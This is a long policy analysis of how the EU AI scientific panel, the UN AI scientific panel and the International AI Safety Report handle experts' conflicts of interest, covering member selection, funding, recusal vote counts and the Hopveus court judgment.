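The time limit is harder to defend. The Commission publishes an expert's form only while the expert is a member, and keeps the data only for the panel's term of office, which ends in 2028 for the first panel. If the panel issues a qualified alert in 2027 and the company is still fighting the consequences in court in 2029, the official copies may be gone. Anyone checking whether a member held shares in a competitor would then need a copy that somebody had saved. An archive of old declarations, perhaps without the details about relatives,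 would solve this.

Outsiders never see the forms of people the Commission turned down or left on the reserve list. They can see which ties the AI Office accepted but not which it refused, so they cannot tell how strict it was.

A reader with the file can check some of an expert's declaration against other sources. Jobs, board seats, research grants, patents and testimony are usually recorded elsewhere, such as in company registers, the acknowledgements of papers or parliamentary records, so a patient reader has a fair chance of noticing if the expert left one off the form. Small shareholdings and relatives' interests are rarely recorded in this way, so the public depends on the expert's word, given "on my honour".

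### The UN panel's unseen disclosures

The United Nations resolution requires experts to keep disclosing conflicts of interest after appointment, "on an ongoing basis". As written, this duty is as strong as the EU's, but the resolution does not provide a form, a look-back period or a threshold. It also does not assign anyone to read the disclosures or require anyone to publish them.

The resolution has no publication rule for money given to the panel's members, although it has one for money given to the panel itself. It invites governments, companies and foundations to support the panel through voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The governments could evidently have written a similar rule for members.

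Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. The resolution left the panel to work out its own rules of procedure, under two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, an assembly of all member governments decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

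The application process reveals little about the disclosures either. Candidates filled in an online form and sent a CV of no more than three pages. The United Nations did not mention conflicts of interest on the web page for the open call. The officials who prepared the Secretary-General's list of 40 names presumably saw whatever the candidates disclosed. The resolution does not make clear whether the governments that voted on the list saw it too.

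In its FAQ, the United Nations describes the duty more broadly than the resolution does, saying that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that "could create a conflict of interest". This wording leaves less to the member's own judgement. If the UN collects disclosures on that basis, its files may be fairly complete, but the public can't see them.

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has a short passage on scientific independence that relies instead on members' legal status as UN "experts on mission" and each member's promise not to seek or accept instructions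 from any government or other source. UN regulations on their conduct and accountability also apply.

A promise to take no instructions is useful, particularly from members who work for a government or a large company. But it does little about members' interests, because a member who owns shares in a company can tell what would raise their price without being instructed.

By late September 2026, the United Nations' *Panel Members* page had still not filled the gap. It gives each member a photograph and a biography of a few lines. The biographies name some current employers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, but they follow no common format and leave out most of what the EU form asks for. Readers learn, for instance, that Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese technology group, and now directs a research laboratory, but not whether Wang still owns shares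 in Alibaba. Wang may well own none, and a declaration would settle the question.

The one exception is Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel. He also sits on the EU panel, so the European Commission has to publish his declaration of interests on its website. None of the other 39 UN members sits on the EU panel.

The article from Umeå, a short opinion piece, tells readers more about its authors' funding than the UN does about most of the scientists on its panel. It ends with a note that one author, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that EU and Wallenberg Foundation grants support the authors' laboratory. The publisher, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is also one of the panel's donors.

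Tucker and colleagues ask the governments and the UN Secretariat for comprehensive declarations from every member. But if the panel writes its own rules of procedure, as Oweke describes, it can include a rule on publishing them without waiting for either. Nothing in the resolution stops an individual member from posting a declaration online.

### The Safety Report's one sentence on interests

The UK government's 2024 principle for the Safety Report was that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". This standard is broad because it covers everyone who contributes, not only the writers, and refers to interests rather than conflicts of interest.

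The procedures that follow do nothing to put it into effect. They cover how the Chair appoints writers, how often the Expert Advisory Panel should meet and how to settle a disagreement over wording. The report must name its contributors, but contributors don't have to fill in a form, and neither the Chair nor the Secretariat has to ask about shares or grants. The review that the government planned before later reports would have been a good opportunity to add this step.

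The affiliations in the 2026 edition help, but cover only the current part of heading 1 on the EU form. Bengio and two of the writers, Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix, are easier to check through the EU panel.

### Public, partial and confidential disclosure

International scientific committees in other fields have long required experts to declare their interests, but they differ on who sees the declarations. Tucker and colleagues place three of them on a range from public to confidential. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' individual forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

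| Body | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| EU panel | Each current member's form | Small or sold shareholdings, most amounts, and the forms of former members and rejected applicants |
| UN panel | A short biography | Whether members disclosed everything, and whether anyone reviewed it |
| Safety Report | Names, roles and affiliations | All other interests |
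| EMA | Each expert's form, by name | Whatever the expert left out |
| WHO | Interests that members disclosed for a particular meeting or report | What changes between meetings |
| IPCC | That a committee reviews the forms | The contents of every form |

The EMA's database is the closest equivalent to the EU panel's file, but the agency helps people search, while the Commission discourages search engines. The database's great advantage is that outsiders such as a rival company, a patients' group or a journalist can compare an expert's form with the public record, and they may know something that the agency's staff do not.

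The WHO ties each disclosure to the subject of a meeting, so a reader can judge an expert's interests against the agenda. Shares in a vaccine manufacturer matter much more at a meeting about that vaccine than at one about road safety. This approach would suit the Safety Report well, because each edition could list its writers' interests at the time of writing. It would suit the EU panel less well, because members can start work on a qualified alert without waiting for a meeting.

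There is also a reasonable case for the IPCC's confidentiality. Experts may tell a committee things they would never publish online, such as a spouse's salary or a job offer they have not yet accepted. The committee can also ask them follow-up questions. And the IPCC relies on hundreds of authors, many of them volunteers, who might refuse to take part if hostile strangers could see their household finances. But confidentiality requires outsiders to trust the committee completely, because they cannot tell whether it reviewed the declarations carefully or simply approved them.

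The UN panel currently keeps declarations private, as the IPCC does, but has no publicly identified committee to make up for it. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing declarations because the panel itself warns about the concentration of power in a few companies. They are probably right, but their argument would be stronger if it addressed the risk that publication deters good candidates. The EU panel offers some evidence on that risk. The call told applicants that the Commission would publish their declarations, and the panel still filled all 60 seats, though nobody knows how many people read the form and decided not to apply.

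## Who chooses the members and who pays for the panels

A declaration of interests is most useful before an appointment, when the people choosing can still pick somebody else. The European Commission chose the members of the EU panel. For the UN panel, the Secretary-General drew up a list and the General Assembly voted on it. The Chair of the Safety Report appoints its writers without needing anyone's approval. Governments have some influence over all three bodies, host them and supply much of their money. A panel can therefore be independent of AI companies and still depend on a state with its own plans for AI.

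### National quotas on the EU panel

The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Applicants could attach a statement from a public authority in their country vouching for their expertise, which let governments support candidates they favored. The Commission chose the members itself and put suitable candidates it did not appoint on a reserve list. The list lasts for the panel's two-year term and is used to replace any member the Commission dismisses.

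The European Commission's implementing regulation limited the Commission's choice of members by nationality. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU's 27 states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). On a panel of 60, that reserves at least 48 seats for them and leaves at most 12 for people from the rest of the world. Each of the 30 countries should have at least one member and may have no more than three.

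The European Commission almost reached that ceiling. Its published list has 49 members from the EU and EEA and 11 from elsewhere: two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three members each, the maximum allowed. Every EU state has at least one member, but Liechtenstein, which is in the EEA but not the EU, has none.

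The quotas came from national governments, according to Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. The regulation needed their approval, and they used this to press the Commission for guaranteed places. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply somebody ready to deal with the most advanced models. Earlier European expert groups had relied on generalists who knew the public debate better than the technology, and Zenner did not want another one. The article appeared while the Commission was still choosing from hundreds of applicants. It urged officials to forget about nationality and look for people who had tested general-purpose models from outside the companies. (Zenner counts Switzerland among the countries with reserved seats. The regulation does not, so the Swiss member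 occupies one of the 12 open ones.)

The Commission may leave a country without a member if no suitable national applied, or if following the rule would leave the panel short of necessary expertise. Zenner wanted the Commission to use this exception freely, but it evidently did not, since all 27 EU states got a member. The four-fifths rule has no exception.

The Commission's stated reason for the quotas is fair geographical representation. The quotas also have a practical use, because national regulators can ask the panel for help, and an expert who speaks their language and knows the local authorities will often be more useful to them than a better-known expert who doesn't. The cap of three also helps protect the panel's independence, since a large country with its own AI developer, such as France with Mistral, could otherwise try to fill the panel with its citizens.

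The panel probably lost less expertise to the guaranteed places than Zenner feared, because the quotas depend on nationality, not on where people work. A Cypriot who tests models in London can take Cyprus's seat. The panel may have lost more to the cap and the ceiling. A fourth German could not be appointed, however outstanding, and the Commission had room for only one more person from all the countries outside the EEA, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

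Quotas can also weaken the independence rules. Suppose the only Maltese applicant who knows how to evaluate models declares a research grant from an AI company. If the Commission needs a Maltese member, it has a reason to decide that the grant is harmless instead of moving on to the next evaluator on its list. There is no sign that this happened, but quotas and independence rules both shrink the pool of candidates, and governments are the ones who will notice if the Commission breaks a quota.

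### The UN's open call and the vote

The UN's call for applications was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations says it received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, which is about 65 for each of the 40 seats. The posts are unpaid.

Two UN agencies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is part of the Secretary-General's staff, also reviewed them. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The reviewers may well have been independent of governments and companies, but all three belong to the UN system. The digital office also now runs the panel's Secretariat, so it helped choose the people it works for.

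Governments could nominate candidates, and the United Nations resolution required the Secretary-General to give their nominations "due consideration" but not to choose their nominees. This wording hid a disagreement. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

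Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly voted to appoint them eight days later. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The Assembly held a recorded vote only because the United States asked for one.

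The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, as AP (2026) reported. The complaint has some basis. The UN has published its criteria and named the reviewing bodies, but it hasn't publicly explained how those bodies narrowed 2,600 people to 40, or how many of the 40 had a government's backing. Outsiders can't tell whether a company employee and a university professor had equal chances of being chosen.

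More openness would probably not have changed the American vote, though. Lovelace also called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel has no authority over AI. Two of its members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado, are American, and no country can have more than two.

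Ukraine had a narrower objection. It supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the member whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, and that this might be a conflict of interest. His United Nations biography describes him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. His job at Sberbank ties him to an AI company as well as a state, because the bank's group develops the GigaChat language models, which appear in the references of the panel's first report.

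No rule excluded Neznamov, since the resolution bars UN employees but not government employees. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, also has an official role, as chair of the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Members with such roles know how governments use scientific advice, but they may find it awkward to sign a report that criticises a policy they helped to write.

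The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing the other 39, and it abstained. A vote on each name would have allowed such objections, but it would also have let governments reject scientists whose opinions they disliked, a much greater threat to the panel's independence. More time and better information would have been a better remedy. Eight days is very short for checking the interests of 40 people, and Ukraine's delegate relied on "available information", which apparently did not include a signed declaration.

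### The Safety Report's Chair

Bengio chooses the Safety Report's writers without a vote. The UK government's 2024 procedures require him to choose people from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise, but they set no quotas for nationality or gender and don't require an open call. The Secretariat handles recruitment and advises on whom to pick.

This method is quick, and it lets the Chair choose people who can work together. It also makes the report's independence depend on one scientist's judgement and acquaintances. If the Chair underestimates the importance of a candidate's tie, perhaps because such ties are common in the field, nobody else can refuse the appointment.

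Governments choose only the Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government's July 2025 list of its members includes officials who help run the other two panels. The EU's nominee, Juha Heikkilä, is an adviser in the AI Office. The UN's nominee, Amandeep Gill, heads the UN's digital office and coordinates the UN panel's Secretariat. India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a professor who has since joined the UN panel. This overlap helps the three bodies avoid duplicating work, but it also makes them less independent of one another than they appear, so a minister should not treat agreement between two of them as two separate opinions.

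### Hosts and donors

Each panel relies on a Secretariat that somebody else employs.

| | EU panel | UN panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the Secretariat | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre | The UN's digital office, with staff from other UN bodies | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila |
| Where the money comes from | The Commission's budget | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | The UK supplies its part of the Secretariat. The 2024 procedures do not mention donors |
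| Whether the experts receive pay | For work that the AI Office requests | No | The 2024 procedures have no rule on pay |
| Who decides the final wording | The panel | The panel | The Chair |

The Commission pays members of the EU panel a fee for working on opinions that the AI Office has requested, whether as rapporteur (the lead expert) or as a contributor, but not for preparing qualified alerts on their own initiative. This rule stops members from creating paid work for themselves, but it also means that they do their most independent work for free. A salaried professor can afford to do unpaid work more easily than a self-employed evaluator can.

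The AI Office and the Commission also influence what the panel works on. The Commission decides who takes on each task, after consulting the chair, and the panel needs the Secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. If a rapporteur wants information from a company, at least a third of the members must support the request, and the AI Office can still refuse it. The members have more freedom with qualified alerts, which they can start at any time and send with as few as 31 of 60 votes. The AI Office can't block an alert, but it has two weeks to deal with it and may close it without acting.

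The Secretariat normally publishes the panel's opinions. It may withhold them to protect trade secrets, which is reasonable, or the "strategic interests of the Union", which could cover almost anything. For example, it might cover an unflattering opinion about a European developer that the Commission hopes will catch up with its American rivals. The Commission is entitled to promote European industry, but the officials who decide what to publish should not have that goal in mind.

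Oweke recalls that governments were unwilling to entrust the UN panel's Secretariat to the UN's digital office and meant to draw on the many UN bodies that work on AI. Those bodies compete for mandates and for a shrinking supply of donations, and governments feared that whichever of them controlled the staff would use the panel to promote its own programmes. The resolution mentions a working group of UN agencies but doesn't rule out the digital office, which ended up with the job of coordination. The *Preliminary Report* lists 21 Secretariat staff, nine of whom, including Gill, work in the digital office.

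Tucker and colleagues point out that the digital office has its own policy mandate, and call for a firewall between it and the panel's scientific work. The UN has built part of this firewall. Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting, and they answer to the panel on the substance of the text and to their university only on administrative matters. The report describes no such arrangement for the nine rapporteurs, who are officials from UNESCO, the ITU and three other UN bodies. This hardly matters if the rapporteurs only take notes, but it matters a good deal if they summarise evidence for the members, because some of them work for agencies with AI programmes to promote.

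Money is a larger problem, because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which in practice means without a new budget. The panel therefore needs donations, and two officials in the digital office handle its fundraising and logistics. By July 2026 the donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

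The UN publishes the donors' names, as the resolution requires, but not the amounts, the conditions or which contributions were in kind. The list would not distinguish a government that lent a meeting room from one that paid for most of the travel. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body worried about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms relies on three rich governments and a fortune from the technology industry. They do not claim that any donor has influenced the panel.

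Because the resolution invites donations from companies, the rules would allow OpenAI to pay for part of the panel that assesses it, as long as the UN made the payment public. No AI company was on the July list, and the UN would be foolish to accept such a gift.

A donor's name also does not reveal what the donor has invested in. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. An investor in an AI company may have much the same interest in the panel's findings as the company. The publication rule would expose that interest only to readers who already knew the donor's investments.

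Tucker and colleagues recommend ring-fenced or pooled funding, so that no single government's money pays for a particular piece of work. This would make it harder to buy influence over one brief, although a large donor could still threaten to leave the pool. A guaranteed share of the UN's regular budget would remove the need for donors, but governments that dislike the panel could try to cut its funds in every budget negotiation. Publishing the amounts and conditions of donations would be less ambitious than either option and could start immediately.

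The Safety Report depends mainly on one government. According to the UK government (2025), the United Kingdom has agreed with the participating countries to provide the Secretariat until they find a long-term international host for it. For the 2026 edition, the United Kingdom shared this work with Mila, an institute that Bengio, the report's Chair, founded. Colleagues who know the Chair well can help the report appear on time, but they are unlikely to be the first to question his choice of writers.

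### Who can change the text

The best-known model of government involvement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help decide which questions it examines, review its drafts, and approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line. Scientists assess the evidence and write the full report. A government that dislikes a finding can press for softer wording in the summary, but it can't rewrite the underlying chapters.

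Tucker and colleagues call this approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem, ahead of its funding. It also has a benefit that the AI panels lack, because once a government has approved a sentence, it can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign academics. But approval is slow. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN panel produced its first report about four months after its first meeting, which would have been impossible if 193 governments had debated every line.

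The Oxford white paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed a form of government approval for the panel's report. An Advisory Council could change the wording by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final text. The aim was to encourage political buy-in. Governments did not adopt the proposal, and the UN panel controls its own text, as the Chair does for the Safety Report. But the Safety Report's Secretariat coordinates the edits that follow the Expert Advisory Panel's comments and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers, so a British official in that role can suggest softer wording without anyone overruling the Chair.

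Governments can still try to influence what the UN panel writes about. The panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. At the June 2026 session, the EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from children to cybersecurity, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The panel may ignore such suggestions. Its first brief, on losing control of AI agents, was not on the EU's list by name, though the list included "recent developments in AI", which is broad enough to cover it. Contact with governments can also help keep members honest. In the same session, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice.

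The United Kingdom had made a similar request in February, urging the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Published procedures would protect the panel from governments as well as from companies. If members removed a finding between drafts, outsiders could at least check whether they had followed their own rules.

The General Assembly's greatest power over the panel is the power to change or end its mandate. In 2027, when governments review the wider UN agreement on digital technology that led to the panel, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. The members' appointments run until February 2029, but the Assembly could change the mandate before then. Governments cannot change the next annual report, due in May 2027, but the members will write it knowing that governments may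 soon decide whether the panel continues.

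## What happens once a conflict is found

The officials who chose the EU panel's members also decide what to do about their conflicts of interest. They can refuse an applicant, restrict a member's work or dismiss the member. Neither the UN panel nor the Safety Report has published a comparable procedure.

### From declaration to dismissal

Tomas, the professor whose laboratory has a grant from an AI company, declares the grant when he applies to the EU panel. Under the European Commission's guidance for applicants, he is eligible without restrictions if officials decide the grant creates no conflict of interest. If they find one, they must either refuse him or appoint him with limits on what he does. They can exclude him from certain meetings or from drafting, and bar him from discussing an agenda item, voting on it, or both.

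The guidance does not mention the simplest way to resolve some conflicts, which is to end the tie that causes them. Marek, the former employee with shares, could sell them before he applies, but the measures officials can choose from do not include a sale.

Outsiders also can't see what restrictions officials have placed on a member's work, because the Secretariat only has to publish the member's declaration. A reader who finds Tomas's grant in the public file can't tell whether officials thought it harmless or barred him from every discussion of the company.

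Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, officials weigh possible conflicts again when they choose a rapporteur and two contributors for a task, along with expertise, availability and security concerns. The Commission may therefore give a task to a member whose grant poses a possible conflict if no other available member understands the kind of cyberattack involved.

This check doesn't apply when members prepare a qualified alert on their own initiative, because the Commission does not appoint anyone to write it. The Secretariat still has a general duty to identify and manage potential conflicts, but the regulation has no procedure for doing so before members draft or vote on an alert. This gap is serious because the alert is the panel's strongest tool.

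The regulation is more precise about a conflict that can arise without a tie to a company. If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must assess whether this job could affect the member's impartiality in a task already under way for the panel. If it could, another member takes over the panel task. The Commission could have written a similar rule for members who acquire a tie to a company during a task.

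A member who breaks the independence rules can be dismissed. The AI Office may take "all appropriate measures", including dismissal, against an expert who takes a job with a provider or fails to update a declaration. The Commission may do the same to members who reveal confidential information.

The regulation uses the word "may", so dismissal is not automatic even for an expert who joins OpenAI mid-term, although the Commission would presumably act quickly. A member who declares a new grant three months late is a harder case, because that is also a breach and the regulation has no scale of penalties. The AI Office could therefore treat the same lapse differently, forgiving a member whose advice it needs and dismissing one whose advice it dislikes. There is no sign that it has done either. The regulation also leaves open what happens to a dismissed expert's drafts and votes.

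### The missing rules of procedure

Much of the missing detail belongs in the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel adopts by a majority of its members, with the Secretariat's agreement. The rules must cover voting and put the principles on independence into practice, and the Secretariat must publish them.

The European Commission's page for the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has no rules of procedure, and the Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November doesn't mention any. The panel may have adopted rules that the Secretariat has yet to post. Among the other bodies under the AI Act, the Advisory Forum adopted its rules on 16 November, Uuk reports, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed new ones two days later.

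The panel needs its rules because it already contributes to enforcement. Its members have suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions at the November meeting. If a member owned shares in one of the companies concerned, somebody should have decided whether that member could stay for the briefing. Without published rules, outsiders don't know who would decide or whether the member could contest the decision.

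### How recusals change a vote

The rules of procedure should also specify how to count recused members. When no one is recused, a qualified alert needs the support of 31 of the 60 members, and a request for information from a company needs the support of 20.

Suppose ten members of a 60-member panel recuse themselves from a majority vote on an alert. If the majority is still calculated from all 60 members, the alert needs 31 votes from the 50 who can vote, or 62% of them, so each recusal has the same effect as a vote against. If the majority is calculated from only those 50 members, 26 votes are enough.

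The percentages in the table are shares of the members who can still vote.

| Members recused | Members left | Alert, base of 60 | Alert, smaller base | Information request, base of 60 | Information request, smaller base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 31 (52%) | 31 | 20 (33%) | 20 |
| 5 | 55 | 31 (56%) | 28 | 20 (36%) | 19 |
| 10 | 50 | 31 (62%) | 26 | 20 (40%) | 17 |
| 20 | 40 | 31 (78%) | 21 | 20 (50%) | 14 |
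| 29 | 31 | 31 (100%) | 16 | 20 (65%) | 11 |
| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 16 | 20 (67%) | 10 |

The European Commission's regulation supports counting the majority out of all 60 members, including any who are recused. It requires a majority "of the members of the scientific panel", not of the members present or the votes cast. The preamble justifies this by citing an alert's possible implications for the provider, which also suggests that the Commission wanted a high threshold. The panel may add "more specific procedures" for alerts in its own rules. Since the regulation requires "at least" a simple majority of the members, the panel could probably raise the threshold but not lower it.

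A member whom officials have excluded from a subject still appears to count as a member for that subject. Nothing in the regulation supports the opposite reading, and the Commission's guidance treats members who abstain from a vote as still on the panel.

On this reading, recusal always helps the company that an alert would concern. A member who owns shares in that company and would have voted against the alert hurts the alert's chances just as much by recusing, while the recusal of a member who owns shares in a rival and would have voted for the alert removes a vote in favor. The company therefore has a reason to allege as many conflicts as it can. Recusals would make no difference if 45 members supported the alert, but they could easily decide the result if the panel were split.

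An alert can need one fewer vote if a member is dismissed rather than recused. A recused member still counts toward the panel's total of 60, so an alert needs 31 votes. If the Commission dismisses that member and the seat is empty on the day of the vote, the panel has 59 members and an alert needs only 30.

If the majority were counted only among members who are not recused, 20 recusals would allow 21 people to issue an alert in the name of a panel of 60. The Commission had a legitimate reason to prevent this, since an alert can do a company a lot of harm. But it could have protected companies by setting a minimum below 31 votes, without making every recusal count as a vote against the alert.

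The panel may also adopt decisions by silence procedure, in which a text passes unless members object before a deadline. Recusal then has the opposite effect, because a recused member says nothing and silence counts as agreement. The panel therefore needs a rule that leaves recused members out of the count. It is unclear whether the panel could issue an alert by this procedure.

### The Hopveus case

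A conflict of interest may undermine a decision even if the votes were counted correctly. The most relevant judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), which concerned a medicine rather than AI.

D & A Pharma, a French company, applied in June 2018 for permission to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The EMA's medicines committee advised against approval in October 2019. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee consulted a specially assembled group of experts. An earlier group had stopped work without giving an opinion after the company complained of irregularities. The committee again advised against approval, and the Commission refused permission in July 2020.

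The company objected to two of the experts. Expert A was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. Expert B was the principal investigator for the European part of a late-stage trial of AD 04, another company's treatment for alcohol dependence. That other company stood to gain if Hopveus stayed off the market.

A lower court, the General Court, rejected the complaint in 2022. It thought the two medicines were not rivals, because Hopveus was for patients who wanted to stop drinking and AD 04 was for those who wanted to drink less. It also pointed out that the experts had given their opinion as a group, that neither A nor B had led the group, and that the company had no evidence that either had said anything biased.

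The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on every point. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies a right to impartial treatment by EU bodies. That right includes objective impartiality, which means that a body must offer enough guarantees "to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias". The test concerns the expert's situation, regardless of what the expert did. D & A Pharma also could not have proved what the experts said, because the group's discussions were confidential.

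The group's joint responsibility for its opinion did not solve the problem either. Any member, not just the chair, can sway a discussion, and the group's opinion could decide what the EMA and the Commission did. The judges also thought the lower court had defined competition too narrowly. A doctor might switch a patient from one medicine to the other as the patient's drinking changed, so the lower court should have considered whether each could replace the other.

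The EMA argued that its policy already balanced impartiality against the need for expertise. The policy set restrictions for each type of interest. An investigator like Expert B could discuss the "relevant medicinal product" but not take part in the final deliberations or the vote. The judges accepted that the agency had broad discretion and that good advice was a legitimate aim, but they ruled that it could not use the wish for a large supply of experts as a pretext for restrictions too weak to guarantee an impartial procedure. Investigators for a rival product, and experts advising a company on one, could not take part in the group's work at all.

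The Court overturned the lower court's judgment because of the errors about conflicts of interest, but it annulled the refusal to authorise Hopveus because the EMA had not followed its own guidelines, as it had to once it had published them. The guidelines entitled the company to a hearing by the agency's standing advisory group on psychiatry. The medicines committee had instead convened a special group without first establishing that the treatment fell mainly outside psychiatry. The annulment did not put Hopveus on the market, and the Court had no power to order the EMA to convene a particular group.

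The judgment soon affected another medicine. Three days before it, an advisory group had met to discuss lecanemab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. On 22 March 2024, eight days after the judgment, the drug company Eisai announced that the EMA had annulled the group's advice. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) attributes the resulting delay to the ruling on experts' interests, not to any concern about the medicine.

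### What the judgment could mean for AI companies

No court has yet applied this reasoning to the EU panel. But the right to impartial treatment binds every EU institution, so it binds the AI Office and the Commission when they enforce the AI Act.

Suppose 33 members vote for an alert about a company's model, and the Commission later fines the company. The company's lawyers discover that one of the 33, who helped to draft the alert, was advising a rival. The Commission probably could not defend the alert by arguing that it would have passed with 32 votes, because the member could also have influenced the other 32 during drafting and discussion.

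The Commission might still be able to defend the fine by arguing that the member's influence had worn off. In the Hopveus case, the experts' opinion was potentially decisive for the result. An alert is further from a fine, because the AI Office has to evaluate it and the Commission then has to build its own case. The more of that work the Commission does itself, the easier this argument is to make. It would be much weaker if the same member had also served as one of the three panel members whom the Secretariat appoints to advise on measures after an alert. The questions that members contributed about OpenAI and Anthropic are probably less open to challenge, since they only led the companies to supply facts.

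The judgment is a clearer warning about restrictions, because the judges found it inadequate to let an expert with a current stake in a rival product join the discussion but not vote. The European Commission's guidance could allow the same arrangement when the panel considers an alert, since it lets officials bar a conflicted member from discussing an item "and/or" from voting on it. AI companies' leading models compete for many of the same customers, and a customer can often switch between them more easily than a patient can change medicines. A panel member who advises one of these companies should therefore stay out of all discussion of its rivals' models.

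A shortage of experts will not by itself excuse weak restrictions. LexisNexis expects the judgment to cause difficulties for the EMA and similar bodies, particularly in rare diseases, where qualified experts are few and most advise companies or work on their trials. Advanced AI has a similar problem. But the judges wanted restrictions in proportion to the importance of each interest, and did not ask for experts with no ties. A trivial past tie would hardly justify the same treatment as a current consultancy.

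In an earlier case about another medicine, the Court of Justice decided in June 2023 that a university hospital with a small drug-making unit did not automatically count as a pharmaceutical company, according to Global Compliance News. By analogy, the ruling suggests that a professor should not count as an AI provider's employee under independence rules just because another department of the university has released a language model.

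The ground on which D & A Pharma won is also relevant to the EU panel, because once the panel's rules of procedure are public, a company will be able to check whether the panel and the Commission followed them. If the rules require a recused member to leave the meeting and the member stays, the company may have a case even if it can't show that the member had any effect. Vague rules would make such a case harder to win, but they would also make it harder to show that the procedure was impartial.

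Court cases protect companies better than they protect the public. A company will challenge a fine if a panel member had a tie to its rival, but it has no reason to complain if a member who owned shares in the company talked colleagues out of an alert. The public would lose out, and a court would have no decision to annul.

### The UN panel and the Safety Report

Disclosure is the only publicly documented step in the UN panel's procedure for handling conflicts. The panel can write its own rules of procedure, but the General Assembly's resolution, the panel's first report and the web page about its members don't describe a recusal rule or a committee that reviews conflicts. In June 2026 the EU asked the panel how it managed conflicts in practice, which suggests that governments did not know either.

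The panel may have a private arrangement for handling conflicts. A member can choose to leave a discussion, and a co-chair can suggest it, but that depends on somebody being willing to raise the matter with a colleague they will work with for three years. If the colleague refused, it is unclear who could insist. The general UN rules on the conduct of experts might help in a case of serious misconduct, but a member who owns shares and has disclosed them has not misbehaved. Somebody still needs the authority to tell that member not to draft a passage the conflict affects.

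The Safety Report handles disagreements by giving the Chair the final say and letting the Expert Advisory Panel record dissent. Neither procedure is a safeguard against conflicts of interest, because both depend on somebody objecting to the text. If a writer with shares in an AI company described one of its safety tests a little too generously, and the other writers found the passage reasonable, the Chair would have no dispute to settle. A recorded dissent shows a nominee's opinion without revealing their interests, so a nominee with a conflict could use it to put a company's view into the report without readers knowing about the tie.

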